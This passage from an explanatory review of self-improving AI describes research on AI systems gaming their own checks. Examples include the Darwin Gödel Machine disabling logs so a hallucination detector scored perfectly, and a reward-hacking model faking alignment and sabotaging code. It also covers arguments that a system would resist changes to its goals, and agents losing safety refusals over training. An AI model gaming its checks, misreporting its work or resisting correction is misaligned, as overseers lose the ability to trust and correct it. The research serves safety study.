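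| Fair | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

So a fairly good checker can make up for a generator that is wrong almost three times out of four. But the rates are averages, and a checker that always accepts one particular mistake, as in the previous section's shared-mistake example, gives no protection against that mistake, however well it does on the rest.

The change is less abrupt in real datasets, which are finite. In simulations with one fairly weak checker, selecting about 10,000 examples gave better results than selecting more.

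Feng and colleagues then trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. But the network's own ratings did not reliably identify the good candidates, since the one it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time.

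The team next trained new networks on the first network's answers. Training on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original training data, produced a worse network than the first. With a perfect check, accuracy almost doubled. The break-even point came with a checker that kept every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones. The formula is stricter, and for a generator wrong 80% of the time it would allow only a quarter of the wrong answers through. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues vary, whereas in a two-class problem each example has only one possible wrong label.

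Their last experiment used news summaries. They trained Meta's Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of human-written summaries, then had it summarise every article in the collection. A model trained on the best eighth of these generated summaries, judged by overlap with the human ones, beat a model trained on the whole human-written collection. But this selection method needs a human summary of every article, so it doesn't save the labour that synthetic data is supposed to save.

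Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections gave results about as good as random selection. Llama-2 selected its own output more successfully. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, and point out that the articles also brought in new information. The result is therefore poor evidence for self-grading in general, but it shows that a model's skill at a task is a bad guide to its usefulness as a judge. A developer should measure a and b on the particular model's output before training, using a sample of outputs whose quality is already known.

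### A ranking of checks

Chen and colleagues rank checks from most to least reliable. Those near the top of the table are harder to fool but apply to fewer tasks.

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks proofs | Applies only to what someone has stated formally |
| Execution | Tests, or a measurement of running time | A wrong program can pass the tests |
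| Learned judge | A language model that scores essays | Has its own biases, and training can exploit them |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's confidence | The easiest to game |

Chen and colleagues observe that systems with checks higher in this order have shown stronger self-improvement. AlphaEvolve relies on the top two kinds, while AI systems that write whole research papers mostly depend on learned judges and do much worse. They call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Present evidence could hardly establish a law, because the kind of check varies with the kind of task. Tasks with proof checkers are precise and self-contained, so a loop might do better on them even with a mediocre judge. A fair test would train the same model on the same task with each kind of check, as Tan's team did for several intrinsic signals and verified answers.

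Even a sound check at the top can approve something useless. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, then uses a formal verifier to confirm that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Simulators are hard to place in the ranking because they run like tests, but their results are only as good as their model of the world. Google says AlphaEvolve has shown potential to stabilise power grids in simulation. Whether the method would stabilise a real grid depends on what the simulator's builders left out, and a loop that searches for high scores may find those gaps.

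### A training loop with nobody in it

The most complete test so far of removing human oversight comes from Amazon. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family for several weeks. Its agents proposed changes, launched training runs, repaired failures and decided what to keep. Nobody intervened between the initial set-up and the final submission. The goal was a high score in Nvidia's public contest, where models must work out the hidden rules behind logic puzzles.

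Each round used eight identical agents. One re-ran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data or a different training schedule. Another agent collected the results in a report. A "meta agent" then rewrote the instructions for the next round, which included a growing list of approaches that hadn't worked.

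The system had two measures of progress: its own development test and the contest's public leaderboard.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The baseline that people had prepared |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Basic training settings improved both scores |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Small gains became hard to tell from chance |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | The development score jumped and the leaderboard barely moved |
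| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | A new search policy brought the best leaderboard score |

In the third round, the agents worked on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. They raised its development score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, and its overall development score reached a record, but its leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. When an agent gave the puzzles less weight in training, the development score on them fell but the leaderboard score didn't.

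The meta agent concluded that the development score was no longer a reliable guide. It told the next agents to look for changes that might lower that score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the kinds of puzzle in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

This counts against the idea that a loop without people must follow a bad measure until it fails. Shi and colleagues consider the change of policy a discovery, and Chen and colleagues see it as a system correcting its own corrupted signal. But people had already done much of the work of detecting the problem. They had instructed the meta agent, in a "constitution" it could read but not alter, to trust the leaderboard over the development score and to treat a gap between the two as a warning. The collecting agent's report also had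 a permanent section for comparing them. The system still had to work out what the gap meant and what to do about it, but it didn't have to decide which measure to believe.

People also supplied the starting model, the data pipeline, the training software and the test code, and checked that everything worked. Every round restarted from this package, and only the instructions carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, as a human team would. They attribute that design's failure to unnoticed variation that accumulated along with the intended changes. In terms of the error model from the second section, the restarts kept the carry-over of errors low. They also make the system less recursive than it first appears, because no round trained further on an earlier winner.

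The last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small enough to be partly luck. The system consulted the leaderboard every round, so it was also selecting for that score, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their result comes from one unrepeated campaign on one contest. They have also run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but those runs had no human entries for comparison, so they show only that the loop can finish.

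### When the score is wrong

A-Evolve-Training had a better measure to fall back on, but many loops don't, and a search that tries thousands of candidates is very good at finding faults in whatever measure it uses. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a fault in the scoring. A developer who looks at 100 candidates has a 1% chance of encountering one. A loop that generates 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a loop that generates 50,000 is almost certain to encounter one. The faulty candidate will often have the highest score, so the loop will keep it and build on it. A test that has worked well for years on human programmers may therefore fail within days when a search optimizes for it.

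Georgiev and colleagues encountered this even in pure mathematics. Some of their problems require a condition to hold at every point of a continuous range. A program can check only a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found solutions that exploited this approximation. The mathematicians call this a "cheating phenomenon". It is a form of reward hacking, though it involves no intention to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

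The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built in 2025, gamed its own measure more directly. Unlike Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, it rewrites its code without first needing a proof, then tests each change and keeps versions that do well. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the team tried to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests that it hadn't run, and wrote an automatic measure to detect this. One version got a perfect score by disabling the records that the measure relied on, without fixing the false claims. The team found this by examining the history of changes. If the system had selected on that score alone, every later version could have inherited the disabled check.

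A check can also cover too little of the work. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents carried out research and wrote it up. An automatic reviewer given only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Human reviews, and reviews that took account of the code and results, showed that these scores were too generous.

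Faults in a test can go unnoticed for a long time. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from SWE-bench that human developers had screened, hence "verified". For each problem, a model has to repair real software, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the full set) reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

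In a loop, the two faults reinforce each other. A version that solves a problem in its own way may fail the faulty test, while one that has memorized the published fix passes. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version is then selecting for memorization. The audit may also understate how many tests are faulty, because it looked at problems that models fail. That is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

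Even when evaluators catch the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating, and it didn't regard the estimates as robust.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 45%, which is below half, so its time horizon is under eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is over eight hours. Leaving out those 15 attempts gives 53%, which also puts the horizon over eight hours. Each choice is defensible, depending on whether the question is what the model can do, what it will do,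 or what it does when it doesn't cheat. An automatic check can apply any of these rules, but someone has to choose which question matters.

### Who writes the check and who repairs it

People wrote the check in every loop described here, except in the board games, where they used the existing rules. The work this takes varies greatly. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, because the quantity they wanted to maximise was already a number. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often couldn't say what they wanted until they had seen a solution that satisfied the rules but was still wrong.

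Expert knowledge also enters through the instructions. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a geometric construction without a hint, it found only mediocre ones. After they told it what size was achievable, it soon found much better ones and eventually matched the known result. In their experience, it always did much better for a specialist in the problem than for anyone else. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, also describes a programmer supplying expert instructions, starting code and the evaluator before the automatic search begins.

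This human work doesn't slow the loop the way reviewing every change does. A mathematician can spend an afternoon on an evaluator that then scores thousands of candidates, so the argument that people are a bottleneck is much weaker where a good check exists. Repairs are harder to plan for, because nobody knows when a search will find the next fault. Amazon's system could detect the fault in its development score by comparing it with the leaderboard, but nothing inside the loop would have revealed a fault in the leaderboard itself.

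Some researchers hope to automate the repairs as well. Chen and colleagues count at least five recent projects that improve the evaluator alongside the system it evaluates, for example by having a model write new tests as its code gets better. They leave open whether this escapes the self-confirming loop or only moves it up a level. A model that writes a weak test for its own weak code runs into the problem described in the previous section. Chen and colleagues also describe a failure that better checks can't fix, in which the score is accurate but the loop keeps improving at a task that is no longer worth doing.

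Researchers also don't know how much external signal a loop needs, a question Chen and colleagues put first on their list of open problems. Existing results are hard to combine because researchers measured the signal in different units. Shumailov's team used the share of original text in the training data, and Feng's team used the accuracy of a filter. Amazon's system seems to have needed very little signal once it was running. If it had submitted all 32 of its candidates, and each score had fallen between 0.80 and 0.87 in steps of 0.01, the leaderboard would have supplied at most three bits of information per candidate, or 96 bits in total. That figure excludes everything people built into the starting package.

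There may be no single minimum, because it depends on what the signal measures. Python could check a million more of Absolute Zero's answers without detecting the reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues.

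## Do a system's goals and safety habits survive repeated self-training?

A check on answers gives no information about properties it doesn't measure, so a model can become more competent and less safe in the same training run. Suppose each round of a loop produces 100 variants of a model and keeps the one with the highest test score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The test doesn't measure how cautious the variants are, so what happens to caution depends on how it correlates with the score:

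- If the two are unrelated, the winner is on average as cautious as the rest. But winners still differ from one another by chance, and over ten rounds these differences typically add up to about three standard deviations, in either direction.
- If cautious variants score slightly worse (a correlation of −0.2), caution falls by half a standard deviation per round, or five over ten rounds.
- If cautious variants score slightly better (a correlation of +0.2), caution rises by the same amount, although nobody selected for it.

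These figures assume that variants inherit their caution and that every round produces as much variation as the last. A refusal usually earns nothing on a test of completed tasks, which is a reason to expect caution to fall. But an agent that keeps honest records of its failures may be better at fixing them, so some good habits could spread without intervention. Experiments are needed to determine whether self-training weakens or strengthens these habits, unless a capable system would protect its goals whatever the test rewarded.

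### The argument that a system would guard its own goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that it would:

1. A system that pursues a goal chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Changing the goal is one of the actions it can consider.
3. A later version with a different goal would serve the present one badly.
4. So the system will avoid the change, and will try to stop others from making it.

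Omohundro gives the example of a system that values books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, it would later destroy what it now works to preserve, so the change would be a disaster by its current standards. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a system that benefits from visibly committing itself to a new goal.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, mentioned in the first section, would enforce this. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, surroundings, code and goal, and part of its program searches for proofs. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search for other changes. Because the machine evaluates every rewrite against its present goal, it can't adopt a change that would undermine that goal. If a system like this existed, it wouldn't need people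 to keep its goals stable.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the description it starts from, and no one can write such a description for a language model. The model's goals, if it has any, are spread across billions of weights, and nobody knows how to state the theorem that would have to be proved about a training update. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore relies on tests instead, and one of its versions gamed them.

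Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system decides whether to accept a change. But in ordinary training, the software adjusts the weights according to the scores, and the model has no opportunity to compare the new version with its current goals or reject it.

### Why a system can't fully vouch for its equal

Even a system that relied entirely on proof would have trouble approving a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

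Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but finds proofs faster. The agent can't work through every action the successor might take, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved from the axioms that the action is safe.
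2. Anything the axioms prove is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't establish the second step. Löb proved in 1955 that if a system T of this kind can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \mathrm{Prov}(S)\rightarrow S,\quad\text{then } T\vdash S$$

If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove the sentence "if I can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and its proofs would be worthless. The agent could therefore accept the second step only for actions it could already prove safe, but the successor was meant to handle the other actions.

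The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if it has one extra axiom, which states that whatever the weaker set proves is true. But that successor can approve only something weaker than itself. An agent that started with 100 layers of such axioms could approve a line of 100 generations, and the last generation could not approve a successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought these solved only part of the underlying problem. The obstacle also matters only to a system that requires proof. People trust arithmetic without having used it to prove its own consistency, and an AI could likewise accept strong evidence. But the small risk this leaves in each generation adds up. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.

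The more basic objection is that preserving a goal makes a system safer only if the goal is a good one. A system that preserved a mistaken goal would resist its developers' corrections as firmly as it resisted accidental drift. Its behavior might be stable, but people could no longer reverse its mistakes, so it would not be "safer" in the second sense given in the first section.

### Would a system decline to build its successor?

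The same premises can also support the conclusion that self-improvement is unlikely. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. (Salib, a law professor, uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

His example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable one to help. Giving the new AI a copy of the goal may not be enough. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, the two are competitors, and the second is stronger. The first could instead tie both systems to one shared score. But training may have left the first AI pursuing something that used to go along with a high score, such as collecting steel, and a more capable successor might raise the score with aluminium instead.

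Salib therefore thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. A system that recognises the danger but can't yet give a successor the right goals would choose not to improve itself. He predicts that systems at roughly human level would be in this position, so progress would pause there, at least if the choice were theirs. He also thinks AI systems would find it easier than people do to agree among themselves not to race.

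The argument is weaker for improvements that leave a system's goals alone. Faster chips, a better search tool or a larger store of facts could make a system much more capable with little risk of changing its goals. The argument also has the same gap as Omohundro's, because developers decide whether to train the next model and could ignore any objection from a future model. Current systems already help build their successors, although nobody has solved how to give those successors the right goals.

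Neither argument can establish what happens to current models during self-training, but several research teams have measured it.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents before and after the agents improved themselves. The researchers call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution", and they looked for it in four things an agent can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

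To study changes to a model's weights, Shao's team tested models from Absolute Zero, the programming-puzzle loop described in the previous section, and a 70-billion-parameter model that had trained on planning tasks it generated itself. After self-training, all the models did worse on tests of whether they would comply with harmful requests. The team then ran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

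Another agent, which operates a computer, trained on tasks it chose by analysing its recent failures. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

An agent's behavior can also change without any training of its weights. One coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, spent three rounds repairing software and writing notes on which strategies worked. When given these notes, the same model refused far fewer requests for harmful programs. Another experiment used an automatic search to improve an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, using harmless programming exercises. The remedy in both cases was an extra instruction, which told the first agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

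| What the agent changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow produced three solutions and combined them into one answer, which is a sensible way to write better code. But the combining step tended to favor the most detailed solution, which is often the most harmful one when someone asks for a harmful program.

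The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, the agent's behavior stayed stable for the first half, so an audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The remedies helped, but none restored the original level of safety. For one Absolute Zero model, a short round of safety training after the loop raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

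These results show that safety habits don't persist on their own, but they are weaker evidence that the absence of people caused the decline. Some of the Absolute Zero models were base models, which had not yet had the safety training that developers normally give before release. The main comparison is also between the same system before and after self-training, rather than with a system given an equal amount of training on human-written tasks. Pu and colleagues cite research in which ordinary further training on harmless data also weakened safety.

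Human reviewers might not have prevented the decline by reading the training data. Shao's team found that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Reviewers would have had to test the model's behavior after each round, though automatic tests could do much of this if someone had decided what to test for.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that training data can pass on a trait that a reviewer might not see in it. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers and trained a second copy of the model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. After this training, the second copy named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. They reported the same effect with more harmful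 traits, including misalignment that the first model had picked up from training on insecure code.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's preference for owls equals v, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. Training the teacher on owls raises its v by 1, which shifts its numbers by 1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to copy those numbers must also raise u + v by 1. Training raises both weights equally, so the student's v rises by 0.5, and it gains half as much preference for owls as the teacher did, from data that never mentions them.

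Cloud's team proved a more general result. Let Δ_T be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and J a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its own change is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, so

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The student's weights can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher's, whatever data the student copies, even if a filter has removed every mention of the trait.

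The result depends on the shared starting point. In a different model, the numbers might depend on u and a third weight, so copying them would not change v. Cloud's team mostly failed to pass traits between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student had. The comparison students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

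| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurred but was much weaker. The first row matters most for a self-improving system because successors in a loop often start from the same base model.

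Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. In one test, a student model chose wolves 50.4% of the time when the prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Tang's team did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect is probably not limited to LoRA, but changing the settings can remove it.

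Developers can also easily test for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with 30 favourite colours, in which students often picked up a colour related to the teacher's instead of the same one. A developer who asked only about the teacher's colour could miss the change.

### Following a trait for ten generations

One transfer from teacher to student doesn't show what happens when the student teaches the next model. In the toy model, all the loss comes in the first transfer. The second student ends up exactly like the first, because the first student's numbers have shifted by the same amount as the original teacher's.

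Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) tested repeated self-training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained three copies on 90 examples that named the owl as an answer. Each copy then wrote 30,000 number lists. The researchers filtered the lists and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those that remained. That model wrote the lists for the next, and so on up to the tenth generation.

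The three teachers mentioned owls every time the researchers asked them to choose an animal, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation after the teachers and to 21.1% by the tenth. As in the toy model, the largest drop came at the first step, although that was also the only step that replaced text about owls with numbers. After that, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value each generation. In the error model from the second section, this corresponds to a carry-over factor of about 0.9, so the trait would fade unless something renewed it.

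The trait became harder to detect before it disappeared. Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every question. When the researchers added this shift to the original model's activity, again without a system prompt, the model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. A developer who had tested the models only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The internal measurement isn't a ready-made way to detect hidden traits, because the researchers built it from the teachers' activity and already knew which trait to look for.

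These three lineages were favourable cases for transmission. Vo's team chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, few lists survived the filter, and the trait died out.

A trait could also grow stronger. In a research agenda from the GPT-4 period, the AI safety researcher Quintin Pope and two colleagues worried about a model that rewrites its own training data and removes texts it rates as implausible. If the model has a slight bias against some group, it will remove slightly more of the friendly texts, and the next model will be more biased. Suppose half the texts about the group are hostile, and each round the filter keeps 90% of those but only 80% of the friendly ones. After ten rounds, 76% of the remaining texts are hostile, even if the filter's bias stays the same.

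The best evidence so far is more reassuring than the arithmetic. For *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Vo and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, hopelessness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then trained them repeatedly on their own output. "Idempotent" means that repeating the operation changes nothing further. Their summary reports that traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which would make the problem easier to notice.

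However, a steady trait is reassuring only if it was a good one. The experiment also counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and a smaller rise could still matter in a longer loop. Most of the models in these two studies restarted from the same base in each round, which limits how much change can build up. Vo's team thinks repeated training on preferences, without the restart, would better test whether traits can grow.

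### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

Researchers introduced the traits in those experiments, but a loop can also produce bad habits of its own, for example through the faulty checks described in the previous section. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks that they knew allowed cheating.

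The model learned to cheat on programming tests, and its behavior also got worse on unrelated tasks. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the research project's own. The usual safety training, based on chat conversations, made it behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

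This connects the two kinds of error that the first section separated. A faulty answer-checker can harm a model's competence by rewarding programs that don't work. A model trained to exploit the fault may also learn a more general disposition to break rules. The developer would then have a safety problem that better test scores would not reveal.

MacDiarmid's team found three remedies that worked:

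- They prevented the cheating in the first place.
- They made the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat.
- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the habit no longer spread to other behavior.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simpler, public training environment, with four or five runs per condition. Cheating again led to wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment, and so did making the environment harder to cheat. Inoculating the model with invented documents instead of a prompt failed, even though the model's answers suggested that it had accepted the documents' claims.

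Preventing the cheating is the most useful remedy for a training loop because it protects both competence and safety. Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, so the next model may still learn from programs that only appear to work. It may also fail to remove the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can hide this sort of misalignment until something in the context triggers it, much as the owl preference appeared only with the right system prompt.

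### Insecure instructions that successors inherit

The Hyperagents experiment in the first section, in which an agent told its successors to skip a security check, is part of a larger study, Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). Its title comes from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) altered to insert a hidden flaw. The compiler also copied this change into any new version of itself, so a programmer could inspect the new version's source code and find nothing wrong.

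Roesner and Kohno asked whether a coding agent that rewrites itself could pass on a flaw in a similar way. They tried this on three published systems, tampering only with the tests each system used to improve itself. Two, including Hyperagents, passed on insecure instructions without any changes to their design. The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, did so only after the researchers changed its instructions. Its designers had told it to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, which seems to have protected it. The result also depended on which language model ran the agent.

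In one of the systems, three AI reviewers had to review every change, and they approved the insecure instruction as a way to raise the score. In one run, the agent described the practice as bad for security and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. This is a reason for caution about replacing a human reviewer with several AI ones, though the study didn't test whether human reviewers would have done better.

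The flaw often survived further rounds on clean tests, as the selection argument at the start of this section would predict, because a clean test neither rewards nor penalises it. Even general security tests didn't reliably remove it. In one system, a test written to penalise this particular flaw made it much rarer but didn't eliminate it, and someone had to know about the flaw to write the test.

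The study involved deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. But the instruction that caused the trouble began as a reasonable response to an unusual testing environment, and an honest developer could create such an environment without realising it.

### How short the experiments have been

Even when people supervise development, safety doesn't improve steadily from one version to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's Gemma models. The third was easier to push into harmful answers than the second, and the fourth was the hardest, though the paper reports this only as a directional result. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four model families and finds that newer GPT and Claude models complied with harmful requests more often than their predecessors,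 while newer Pixtral and Qwen models did so less often. None of these models came from a closed loop, so a fall in safety between two versions isn't, by itself, evidence that self-training caused it.

Studies of self-improving systems have followed safety for only a short time, and the larger models in them mostly kept the same weights throughout.

| Experiment | What changed | Size of the largest model (parameters) | Length |
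|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, tested every ten steps | Weights | 7 billion | 200 steps of one training run |
| Coding agent with notes | Memory | 480 billion | 3 rounds |
| Workflow search | Workflow | 72 billion | 20 rounds |
| Owl lineages | Weights, from the same base each time | 7 billion | 10 generations |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with tampered tests | The agent's code and instructions | 397 billion | 21 generations |

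Nothing in the table resembles a leading model training its successor, which then trains the next model from where it left off. Larger models might keep their safety habits better because they understand them better, or they might lose them in ways that are harder to detect. Ten generations would also be too few to reveal a decline of, say, 1% per generation.

Pu and colleagues found that research on systems that reuse their own improvement methods focuses more on gains in ability than on whether safety limits still hold and people can still intervene. They recommend continuing one version of a system in two ways with the same budget, so that any difference must come from the method of improvement. This design could also test human oversight directly if one copy continued with reviewers who could reject changes and the other continued without them.

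## How reliable are people as checkers?

Reviewers who can reject changes protect a loop only if they recognise the bad ones. One argument in the second section for removing people was that reviewers often miss bad changes, and that training on their grades carries their mistakes into the model. This premise has the most evidence of any used to argue for removal.

### Noise, bias and flattery

Most human grades reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Constitutional AI partly replaced. A reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of answers, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A modest number of human judgments, including any mistaken ones, can therefore shape millions of answers.

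People often disagree about which of two AI answers is better. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers independently judged the same 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78%. Each agreed with an AI judge on about 75%, so in this small sample the AI agreed with each person nearly as often as the two people agreed with each other. It is hard to say whether 78% is typical, because most major RLHF papers don't report how often their graders agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026).

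Disagreement among checkers does limited damage if their errors are independent. If nine people each misjudge 30% of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 10%. But if all nine misjudge the same 30%, the vote is wrong on 30% too, and hiring more people who make the same errors won't help.

Graders' errors don't seem to be entirely random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that graders' inconsistencies lean in particular directions. When they removed the least consistent graders, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some grades don't reflect preferences, because people will answer questions they have never thought about. The flips don't prove that the remaining graders were right, but they show that the verdict depends a good deal on which graders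 the developer keeps.

Many people share a bias towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing comparisons, which found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Models trained on such comparisons can become sycophantic, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can make the bias stronger in the model than it was in the people.

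The effect is easy to reproduce on paper. Reward models usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training can turn a slight bias in people's judgments into a strong bias in the model. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training on the standard objective multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model flattered half the time, the trained model flatters 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05.

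### Learning to look right

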